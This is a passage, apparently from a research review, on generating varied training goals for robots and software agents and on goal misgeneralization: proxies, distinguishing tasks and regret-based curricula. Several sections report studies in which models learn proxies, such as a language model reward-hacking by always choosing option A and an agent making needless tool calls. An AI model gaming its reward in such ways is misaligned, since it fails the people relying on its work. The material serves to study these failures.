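The evidence is more favourable to models when they judge which tasks are interesting, as OMNI asks its model to do, than when they choose what to do next. In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people and 12 models rated how interesting they found problems based on American school mathematics contests. The squared correlation between people's average ratings and a model's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. The best models therefore predicted the average person's rating about as well as another group of people would. However, one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", and including such an obviously dull problem makes agreement easier.

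The models were worse at reflecting how much people disagree. For almost every model, repeated ratings did not match the spread of human opinions, but pooled ratings from four models did. The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The squared correlation was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A goal proposer that rates tasks for interest may therefore be ranking them largely by how hard they look. But most models in the potion game picked easy goals, so a model's ratings may not predict its choices.

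The agreement also weakened when models wrote the problems. For these, the best correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.34, which could be due to chance, compared with up to 0.88 for problems based on real contests. The lower figure is more relevant to systems like OMNI-EPIC, which uses a language model to judge tasks that a language model has invented.

### What newer models do with free time

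Several studies have given models more freedom than a menu of six options. The most recent, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), put agents on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task for 30 hours. Agents that used Claude Opus 4.7 built towers, climbed, drew patterns, invented sports and ran physics experiments. They showed far more variety than most models did in the potion game, but the prompt described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, and the study had no human comparison group.

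Other experiments suggest that models prefer abstract activities. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on their choice. Nearly all preferred questions that invited abstract reflection to questions that people had posted on Quora. The models were also more likely to pick the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Of 400 essays the models wrote on topics of their choice, 84% were contemplative. These results fit the lack of household tasks in GPT-4o's suggestions, but Wang and colleagues did not test people, who presumably also dislike tedious work.

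The choices vary by model as well. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they could do what they wanted. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 became organised projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 became reflections on the model's own nature. The agents could only store notes and message an operator, which left them few practical things to do.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes experiments with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which could access files and run code. It set itself standard programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and a palindrome checker. It also repeated tasks when it had failed to record them. Prompting it to store each task, action and outcome gave the most diverse results, so some of the repetition came from poor records rather than a preference.

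None of these studies asked a model to choose goals for another agent to train on. A model that avoids tedious tasks when it must do them itself might still propose them for a robot.

### Likeness to people and usefulness for training

People's choices are an imperfect standard for training goals. Molinaro and colleagues ran a second game, in which players fill nets with one kind of sea animal and lose their catch if they switch to another. People tend to keep filling a net after a better offer makes it worth switching. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and higher scores mean more excessive persistence, people scored 3.17, Gemini 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. A model that matched people exactly would also persist too long, and the researchers note that matching human goal selection is not always desirable.

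A more direct test of usefulness is to see what an agent can do after pursuing its chosen goals. Cloos and colleagues gave their 13 experienced agents four new tasks on the island and compared them with 13 agents that had never been there. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, and the newcomers placed 3.5. Eight experienced agents and two newcomers built more than two five-block towers in an hour. On a fourth task, building the tallest single tower, the groups did about equally well. These results show that agents can learn useful skills from goals whether or not people would have chosen them. They do not show how the same goals would affect a trained policy, because the agents learned by writing notes and did not change their network weights.

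One of those agents chose varied goals that still left a gap. In 25 consecutive sessions, it used blocks to draw a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, deliberately choosing one it had not made before. None of these goals required it to climb. The agent never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms, and it never reached a platform during its 30 hours or in the later tasks.

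Whether departing from human choices does harm depends on what the agent is for. A household robot, for example, needs the chores that GPT-4o mostly left out. In the room experiment, people wrote about 184 household and relaxation tasks, while GPT-4o, given their profiles, wrote about 29. Designers could restore the human proportion by having the robot practise each of those 29 tasks about nine times as often relative to the others, but the robot would still have only 29 such tasks to learn from. People also favour some activities heavily in their lists, and the task lists they write for robots are uneven too.

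Copying people's choices perfectly could even make proxies harder to remove. A request to move the red cup before fetching it would expose the robot that always reaches left. But few people would ask for that, so a goal proposer that had learned to imitate them would be unlikely to suggest it.

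## How much of a task space do generated sets cover, and does forcing coverage help?

The room experiment showed that GPT-4o rarely proposes chores that many people think of, but it didn't show how much of the possible work both GPT-4o and people miss. Measuring that requires a list made before anyone proposes a task. In *RoboGene*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed 8 kinds of scene, 118 manipulation skills (such as "fold", "scoop" and "insert") and 1,137 objects, then counted how many of these appeared in tasks from different sources.

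Demonstrations on real robots are costly, so it matters which tasks operators record. The tasks came from five sources: human experts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a program that joined list entries mechanically, and RoboGene, a system built around GPT-4o. Each source supplied 900 tasks, split equally between one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots. Operators tried each task five times.

| Source | Skills covered | Objects covered | Operators' success rate |
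|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.7% | 35.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 31.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 21.7% | 67.9% |
| Simple program | 48.4% | 21.5% | 48.1% |
| RoboGene | 91.5% | 63.2% | 99.0% |

In the table, people covered more objects than either language model but fewer skills. Simple actions such as picking and placing made up more than 40% of their set. Although people could look up every task written so far, they soon ran short of ideas and began swapping one object for another or changing its position, which is consistent with the table. Zhang and colleagues count these small variations as a weakness, but a task that differs only in an object's position can be a distinguishing task.

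GPT-4o and Gemini had the complete lists in their prompts but used only 30 and 29 of the 118 skills, leaving out allowed ones such as "scoop". Nearly 90% of GPT-4o's tasks took place in a home, kitchen or office, compared with the 37.5% expected from an even spread over the eight scenes. Both models also stopped finding new objects, GPT-4o at about 350 and Gemini at about 250. Unlike the people, the models had no external record of their earlier tasks, so these figures describe their default behavior. A model given its own tallies might do better.

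The coverage figures also depend on the researchers' use of string matching to compare names. Some entries are as specific as "Grey IKEA bowl", so a model that wrote "bowl" may have received no credit. Gemini named 515 different objects, of which 247 matched the list. Looser matching would not raise skill coverage much, however. GPT-4o named 35 different skills and Gemini 46, so even if every name had matched an entry, neither would have reached 40%.

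### Least-used sampling

RoboGene addresses this by counting how often it has used each scene, object and skill. Each round starts with the least-used scene. RoboGene first discards objects and skills whose names are too unlike the scene's description (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less), which prevents tasks such as folding a microwave in a factory. From the rest, it shortlists those it has used least. If "pick" has come up sixty times, "scoop" once and "pour" never, RoboGene adds "pour" and "scoop" to the prompt before "pick".

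GPT-4o then writes a task from the candidates, including an instruction and a starting position for each object. Three further model calls criticise the draft, one on whether this type of robot could do the task, one on whether the task is novel and demanding enough, and one on whether it uses only the candidates. A final call revises the draft using these comments. The tallies go up only after a person has verified the task.

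When a task fails, RoboGene stores a general lesson for later revisions. In one example, operators could not write the digit 2 on a whiteboard with a pair of fixed arms because they sat facing the robot and their controls were mirrored. RoboGene stored a warning against fine drawing on such robots, and later changed a request to draw an arrow into one to wipe the board, though the arms themselves may have been able to draw. Feedback of this kind makes the goal set easier to record but can also remove a type of task for reasons unrelated to what the robot could learn.

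Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Skills covered | Objects covered | Operators' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.5% | 63.2% | 99.0% |
| Without least-used sampling | 50.0% | 44.9% | 98.7% |
| Without critique and revision | 76.3% | 57.0% | 97.2% |
| Without stored lessons | 81.4% | 60.2% | 85.0% |
| Random candidates, no critique or lessons | 53.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

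Least-used sampling contributed most to coverage, and the stored lessons to feasibility. The last row helps explain why counting how often each skill is used improves coverage. Balanced random sampling should offer every skill many times over 900 tasks, yet GPT-4o used barely half of them, presumably because it kept choosing familiar skills from those offered. Under least-used sampling, a skill that GPT-4o doesn't choose keeps its low count, so it is offered again in later rounds. Eventually most of the candidates are skills the model has rarely used.

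More than a third of the objects still went unused, perhaps partly because RoboGene's similarity filter excludes any object whose name isn't similar enough to at least one of the eight scene descriptions.

### Robots trained on the broader set

To see whether coverage helps a policy, Zhang and colleagues took 300 tasks from each source except the simple program and recorded 15 demonstrations of each task. They pretrained a separate copy of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on each set, then fine-tuned each copy on five new two-armed tasks, such as hanging cups and lubricating gears, with 50 demonstrations per task. The tests under changed conditions used unfamiliar objects, different backgrounds, distracting objects, altered lighting or new wording.

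| Source of pretraining tasks | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 17.8% |
| RoboGene | 48% | 40.2% |

The first column is based on 100 attempts per policy and the second on 1,500. Under changed conditions, the success rates of the other three policies fell by roughly half, while the RoboGene policy kept more than 80% of its success rate. All four policies had the same amount of data. The researchers had also removed infeasible tasks from every source before recording, so infeasible suggestions from the language models don't explain the gap.

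It is less certain that coverage explains this result. The ablation measured only the sets of tasks, not policies trained on them. RoboGene's critique step also steers generation toward harder tasks, with tools, deformable objects and longer sequences, and the policy may have learned more from these than it would from simple ones. The other three sources don't settle the question. GPT-4o's tasks covered more skills than people's did, but the policy trained on them did slightly worse. Training a policy on tasks from the version without least-used sampling would test the effect of coverage much more directly.

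### What the lists leave out

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their lists limit what RoboGene can propose. RoboGene keeps no tally for an unlisted skill, so it can't identify that skill as neglected. The eight listed scenes are domestic, education, industry, kitchen, laboratory, medical, office and retail, with no garden, farm or street. RoboGene could therefore reach 100% coverage of its lists and still give a robot no practice outdoors. A person has to notice such gaps and extend the lists by hand.

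The tallies also count each skill and object separately, so RoboGene could use "pour" and "measuring cup" often without ever generating a task in which a robot pours from a measuring cup. There are 134,166 possible skill-object pairs, and although many make no sense, 900 tasks can include only a small fraction of them.

RoboGene keeps no tally of object positions. For two-armed robots, its task format divides the table into 18 cells, and GPT-4o chooses the cell where each object starts. The counting rule would not stop it from placing the red cup on the left every time. Counting how often each object starts in each cell would be a simple addition, and would direct the model towards the layouts it had used least.

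The robot tests might not reveal such a problem, because none of them put the intended goal in conflict with a specific proxy. A policy that has learned to reach for the place where a cup stood will still succeed if an unfamiliar cup stands there, or if the lighting or background changes. The results are good evidence that the RoboGene policy is more robust to changes in appearance and wording, but they don't show whether coverage removes a proxy.

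### More tasks or more kinds of task?

Designers of software agents face a similar choice. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling *tools*, such as a web search or a drug database. If a model invents the tasks first, many turn out to be impossible with the tools provided. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the tools first and writing the tasks afterwards.

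DIVE starts with a topic (such as the cancer drug erlotinib), a random set of 15 to 50 suitable tools, and a few sample questions that suggest possible forms. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the topic with up to six tool calls. A separate model call then writes a question whose answer follows from the results, and the next investigation starts from that question. After three rounds, DIVE keeps the final question with its answer and tools. One such question, whose answer is 10 mg, asks the agent to identify a drug from several database codes and work out the difference between its two tablet strengths.

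As in hindsight relabelling, the task describes something that has already happened, so at least one solution exists. DIVE also shares the main limitation of relabelling, which is that it can write tasks only about results the investigating model happened to obtain.

Chen and colleagues used these tasks to compare breadth with quantity. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on another model's successful solutions. In one series, they kept the number of tasks at 12,000 while expanding the tools from finance alone to include medicine, biology and academic research. In the other, every task used web search and browsing, and the number of tasks grew from 12,000 to 48,000. The broad set of 12,000 did better than the narrow set of 48,000 across benchmarks with unfamiliar tasks.

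However, the two series differ in more than breadth, because the finance tasks already used far more tools than the search tasks. In a fairer second experiment, both versions began with finance and grew to 48,000 tasks, one by adding new combinations of finance tools and the other by also adding new fields. The number of distinct tool combinations grew at a similar rate in both, but performance improved faster and levelled off later with the new fields. New kinds of tools therefore helped more than new combinations of existing ones.

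Chen and colleagues also sorted solutions into 222 patterns of looking things up and processing the results. In sets of 48,000 tasks each, solutions to the search tasks covered 65 patterns and solutions to DIVE's tasks covered 153. This kind of coverage is harder to achieve by swapping names, because replacing one company with another in a question leaves the pattern unchanged. The average benchmark score after fine-tuning was 22.5 with the search tasks and 32.2 with DIVE's.

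Narrow training can make an agent worse at other work. A team that included several of DIVE's researchers trained WebExplorer-8B to search the web, starting from the same base model as DIVE. WebExplorer-8B scored 17.8% on MedAgentBench, a test that involves patient records, while the base model scored 38.4%. The DIVE model scored 57.3% after further training by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to rigid search-and-browse routines.

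DIVE's breadth is still limited by its 373 tools, which the researchers collected from public services before generating any tasks. Of these tools, 169 concern finance. Adding a field such as law would mean finding and testing new tools.

### Coverage of a list that a model wrote

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, shifted more of this work to language models. The researchers supplied the names of 12 broad domains, such as finance and travel, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 65 applications with 1,062 functions, each performing one operation, such as showing a shopping cart or removing an item from it. Another model simulates the applications, which nobody built, and is meant to keep their responses consistent. For example, an item that the agent removes should be missing the next time it opens the cart.

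Their sampling rule resembles RoboGene's but leaves more to chance. If c(a) is the number of tasks that have used application a so far, the probability of choosing it next is

p(a) ∝ 1 / (1 + c(a)).

For three applications with 0, 4 and 9 previous uses, the probabilities are 77%, 15% and 8%. The prompt also lists the ten least-used functions of each chosen application for the model to prioritize, though it may use others.

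In the finished dataset, agents had called 1,058 of the 1,062 functions (99.6%) at least once and 996 at least five times. Lee and colleagues credit the sampling rule, which probably helped, although they also spread the tasks over 360 combinations of difficulty, type and size. But Gemini wrote the list of functions, so the 99.6% gives no information about functions that Gemini left out. RoboGene's 91.5% is more informative about such omissions because people wrote its list independently of the model that proposed the tasks.

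A balanced set of proposals can also become unbalanced before training. By design, half of the 360 combinations involved one application, 30% involved two and 20% involved three. Filters then removed tasks that a model judged unsuitable and attempts in which the agent failed.

| Applications per task | Planned combinations | Tasks that passed the first check | Successful solutions used for training |
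|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| Two | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Three | 20% | 14% | 6% |

Most of the loss came at the last step, which keeps only the tasks that were solved. Tasks that span several applications are harder to solve, so this step shifts the goal set towards simple ones. A designer who measured coverage on the proposed tasks would miss this shift. One remedy would be to add a task to the tallies only after it is solved, so that the sampler keeps proposing more of the kinds of task that the filters remove.

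Lee and colleagues also tested breadth while holding the amount of data constant. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,524 solutions drawn from 3 to 12 domains, then tested it on two unseen benchmarks of everyday and office software. The overall score rose steadily from 62.5% to 67.7% as the number of domains increased. This is a cleaner comparison than DIVE's first one because only the number of domains changed, although the team added the domains in a single fixed order. Training on three domains already gave most of the benefit. Before training, the model completed 57.1% of the office tasks but only 25.2% and 15.4% of tasks in the two parts of the other benchmark.

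### Near-duplicates in a broad corpus

Counts of domains or tools can make a goal set look more varied than it is. In a survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that methods for checking correctness are well established, but the evaluation of diversity "remains under-researched". Jeong and Yoon (2026) give an unusually detailed check in *AGENTMERCURY*, which uses language models to create simulated companies with working business software. Their training set has 43,300 tasks in 4,326 companies, with 2,287 different industry descriptions and 842 tools.

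Jeong and Yoon compared the tasks by their wording, using a similarity score that gives more weight to rare words. Most tasks closely resembled another task in the set, with a median similarity of 0.83 between a task and its closest match. For 8.3% of tasks, or about 3,600, the closest match was nearly identical, with a similarity above 0.99. The average similarity between two random tasks was only 0.13, which on its own would suggest great variety.

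Most of the nearly identical pairs of tasks came from templates that different companies shared. Only 17% came from the same company, compared with about 78% if the repetition were due to each company having ten tasks. Adding more companies with the same templates would increase the number of industries but also produce more near-duplicates.

The tasks are less varied in structure than the number of industries suggests. Customer relationship management software is the main system in more than half of them. Every company has the same ten basic tools, and each extra type of record adds four, so a task always has 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 tools available. A coverage score based on industries would therefore be very different from one based on what the agent has to do.

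Tasks with similar wording aren't necessarily redundant, though. Two companies might both ask the agent to correct a customer's billing record, but the error could be in the invoice at one company and in the contract at the other. An agent that always edits the invoice would pass the first task and fail the second. Like OMNI's filter for boring tasks, a filter that removed near-duplicates by their wording could easily delete the second task.

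## When does a varied goal set separate the intended goal from a proxy?

Training can remove a proxy only if following it earns the agent less reward than following the intended goal. If two goals rank all possible behaviour in the same order on every training task, an agent does equally well pursuing either one, so training on that reward cannot separate them, however many tasks there are.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this kind of situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. Their paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the definition is general. Let U be the goal that training rewards, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions that training includes. Write Π*(U, σ) for the set of policies that achieve U best under condition σ. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

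Π*(U, σ) = Π*(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S.

The definition compares only the best policies, so two ambiguous goals may still rank poor attempts differently.

Suppose also that pursuing Ũ leads to very bad results by the standard of U somewhere outside S, and that the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally within S. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an agent that pursues Ũ in the new conditions. The lemma gives no probability of this happening. In practice, a network may learn some goals more easily than others, and the lemma does not cover a training method that reliably favours the intended goal for this reason.

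Their example is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are right in the training set. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" therefore have the same best policy on the training set. The two goals differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, so another million examples that the engineer can judge correctly would not separate them.

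A proxy can survive training under an even looser condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, but not necessarily the reverse. Suppose the intended goal is to put a cup anywhere in the sink, and the proxy is to put it in the left half. A robot that always uses the left half gets full reward, although many other policies would too. It fails only when the left half is full of plates.

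### An example with twenty proxies

Imagine a language model that generates training tasks for a robot, and 20 proxies that the robot might learn. For 16 of them, each new task has a 1% chance of being a distinguishing task. For the other four, the chance is zero, because the model never varies the relevant feature. If the tasks are independent, the probability that a given one of the 16 has met at least one distinguishing task after n tasks is

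1 − 0.99ⁿ.

After 500 tasks, this is 99.3%. If the proxies are also independent of each other, the probability that all 16 have met one is about 90%, and it rises above 99.9% after 1,000 tasks. The other four never meet one, no matter how many tasks there are.

Assuming that the tasks are independent is optimistic. If the 500 tasks consist of 50 groups of ten near-copies, the chance of separating each of the 16 proxies from the intended goal falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

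Even if training includes a distinguishing task, the robot may still learn a proxy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the robot follows one of the 16 proxies, scoring 0 on the 1% of tasks that distinguish it from the intended goal and 1 on the rest. Its average reward is 0.99. Ordinary training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so it could easily stop there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Suppose a policy pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in reward on each distinguishing level, and training stops once a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that meets this stopping condition still pursues the proxy and loses more than βC on average after deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a policy can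 come within 0.02 of the best possible average in training and then lose an average of more than 0.72 out of a possible 1 after deployment.

Training for longer should reduce ε, and it helped somewhat in one of the team's grid worlds. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most of the alternative methods described below.

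The share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs also depends on how prominent the proxy is in its observations. In the same world, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish. The researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's observations and the cheese's position only once. With a single copy of each, ordinary training worked fairly well even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies of the dish's position made training much more likely to fail.

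### Practising where the agent falls short

Instead of sampling tasks at fixed rates, designers can give the agent more practice where it does worst compared with what is possible. This shortfall is the agent's *regret*. If V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ, its regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always runs to the top left corner has no regret in a maze with cheese in that corner. If the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, the mouse could have scored 1 but scores 0, so its regret is 1. A program that looks for high regret will therefore pick out the distinguishing levels without anyone telling it what the proxy is.

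In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret, while the agent learns to minimize it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this would work if both were optimized well enough. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, even if all of them are distinguishing levels. The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct on those levels and that the adversary can choose them.

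The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | About 10% |

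The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional tests at 0% and 100%. One regret-based method, PLR, draws levels from the ordinary generator, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these alterations never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could fill its store with variations on any distinguishing level it had found.

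Both methods did better than ordinary training in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version learned the intended goal when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best combination was ACCEL with an oracle, a program that calculates the highest possible score on each level. It performed well in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Regret-based runs took about twice as long as ordinary ones.

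Designers rarely have such an oracle. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested a practical estimate, which subtracts the agent's current score from its best score so far on the level. The estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieves a high score there by luck. Its best score therefore stays too far below what is possible, and a level with high regret appears to have little.

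Some failures also remained in a simpler world. The researchers tested policies from Cheese in the Corner with the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze. They found "blind spots", positions where a policy still failed even though it succeeded at others.

Choosing the tasks with the lowest scores is a poor substitute for choosing those with the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, an adversary that chose by lowest score filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents did poorly even on ordinary mazes. A language model asked only for tasks that an agent will fail could go wrong in the same way, since impossible tasks are easy to write.

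Other selection rules avoid impossible tasks but might also exclude tasks that separate the intended goal from a proxy. *Dreaming in Code* selects levels by *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. An agent that always runs to the corner will almost always miss cheese placed elsewhere, so those mazes have low learnability until the agent starts to change its behaviour. OMNI's measure of learning progress has the same weakness, since it is zero for a task that the agent always fails. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

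Better estimates of regret may help. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, say that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in large environments. Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage, identified these levels better in their experiments. They combined it with a generator that receives feedback more often while it builds a level, and the combination outperformed existing methods by a wider margin in larger environments.

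### Tasks that the generator cannot make

Selecting tasks by regret can increase the share of a rare task, but it can't add tasks that the generator never produces. If an adversary picks distinguishing tasks twenty times as often as the generator produces them, their share rises from 1% to 20%, but a share of zero doesn't change. In the example with 20 proxies, regret-based selection could give the robot much more practice on tasks that distinguish the intended goal from 16 of them, but it would not help with the other four.

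The grid worlds show this limit. PLR can replay only the levels that its generator has produced. In the main experiments, ACCEL's alterations did not move the cheese out of the corner, so when the generator always put the cheese there, ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to amplify. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese to a random position, it found distinguishing levels, even though the original generator never produced any, and learned the intended goal.

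Changing what a generator can vary therefore helps more than running it for longer. Suppose a designer changes the prompt in the 20-proxy example so that each of the four missing kinds of distinguishing task makes up 0.5% of the output. For each of the four proxies, the chance that 500 tasks include at least one that separates it from the intended goal is then about 92%. With the old prompt, that chance would still be zero after 50 million tasks.

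In a maze, adding the missing variation is easy because a level consists of walls and a few objects. A program can move every object at random without knowing which position matters. A household task has no such complete description. Its features include the position of the cup, the lighting, the time of day, who is in the room, whether the sink is empty, and many others. A language model that writes tasks mentions only some of these features, and a regret score can rank only the tasks the model has written.

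### Which goal the agent learns when the reward doesn't decide

When several goals earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Brown and Young studied this in small mazes, each containing a single rewarded object such as a red cross. In a maze with a red cross, "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" all earn the same reward. The researchers trained 12 agents on one kind of object each and 96 on two kinds, one after the other. They then placed 276 different pairs of objects in new mazes, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

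The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the rest. Training had not required consistent preferences between objects, since no training maze contained two. The cross shape influenced the agents' choices most, and the colour black least.

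The researchers developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. In a simplified version, every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, and the increase is divided among its features according to how quickly the network learns each one.

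In the following invented example, the fixed level is 5, and the network learns "cross" four times as quickly as either colour:

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black crosses only | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A black cross already has a value of 4 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 1, mostly to the value of the shape. The agent learns little about black because it already goes to crosses. It also keeps its preference for red because the second stage contains no red objects that it could learn to ignore. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents.

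Adding new goals does not remove an old preference unless acting on that preference hurts the agent's performance on some of the new tasks. A goal set could contain hundreds of different objects, but if each one appears alone, the agent never has to choose between them. Putting a second object in the maze can create that choice, since an agent that goes to the wrong one wastes steps. Brown and Young trained further agents with such distractors, for a total of 298. Their method predicted these agents' preferences well even when they had fitted it only to agents trained without distractors.

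Reversing two training stages sometimes changed an agent's preferences considerably, but a version of the method that ignored order predicted preferences almost as well overall. The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one run per training history. Its agents received no instructions, so it cannot show how preferences form in a goal-conditioned policy.

Language models can learn proxies from ambiguous rewards too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer. The problems were all different and every reward was correct, but no problem distinguished solving it from choosing A. On new questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and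 the model chose A 94% of the time.

Larger models from another family, Qwen2.5, mostly kept solving the problems. This is consistent with the lemma, under which ambiguity allows a model to learn a proxy but does not force it to. Even the models that learned the proxy often kept the underlying skill. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option on a test question, its written reasoning still supported the correct answer about 66% of the time, according to a language-model judge. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning.

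The researchers then trained the affected models for another 200 steps on questions with shuffled options, which are distinguishing tasks. Some recovered, but others continued to favour A, particularly on unfamiliar subjects. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management. Adding distinguishing tasks late can correct a proxy in one area but not in others.

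A task that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy also needs a reward that reflects the difference between them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones. They attached an irrelevant tag, which looked like a reference to a web index, to the factual questions only. When they attached it to school mathematics problems, the share of needless searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it) because the agent could ignore the search results and still answer correctly.

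Adding mathematics problems with the tag to the training set might therefore have helped little, because a reward for correct answers hardly penalises a useless search. Yang and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. This removed almost all of the effect.

They did not find the same problem when they attached code-like tags to the mathematical questions. During training, the agent improved greatly at factual questions but barely improved at mathematics, so they suggest that a shortcut forms only once an agent has learned to use the tool. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

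### Can a language model find the missing tasks?

A few distinguishing tasks are sometimes enough. In CoinRun, 2% of levels sufficed, and one in 100,000 was enough for ACCEL with an oracle. Designers can also ask a language model to look for the missing variation instead of waiting for it to appear among ordinary suggestions.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) made an early attempt in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner, or in a region around it whose size they varied from 1 to 10. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the problem and examples of the mouse's routes, and asked how the mouse might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo's response included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in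 training.

The researchers recorded the mouse's behaviour in mazes with the cheese elsewhere but did not train it there, because they wanted a method for cases where designers cannot change the training environment or obtain rewards in a new one. They used GPT-4 to label which recording in a pair was preferable, and trained a reward model on 1,800 of these comparisons. The mouse then finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the original reward.

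This improved performance in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes and made no difference for the other three, including size 1, where the cheese never left the corner. The formal condition explains the result at size 1. The reward model may well have learned to penalise a mouse that runs to the corner and misses the cheese, but this could not happen in any maze in the original training set.

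GPT-4 could do this without being good at mazes. It solved only 10% of them. It correctly judged whether a given route reached the cheese 77% of the time, whereas guessing would have scored about 50% because half of the test routes reached it. A model may therefore be able to spot a weakness in an agent's training even when it cannot perform the agent's task.

But the test was easy in other ways. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that the mouse would fail in some settings, and they described each maze using only walls, open paths, a starting point and a goal, which leaves few things to vary. The answer printed in the paper lists eight possible problems, including the location of the cheese, the size of the maze and moving walls. The researchers already knew the proxy when they chose which suggestion to use. The maze was also a published example of goal misgeneralization, so it may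 have been in GPT-4's training data.

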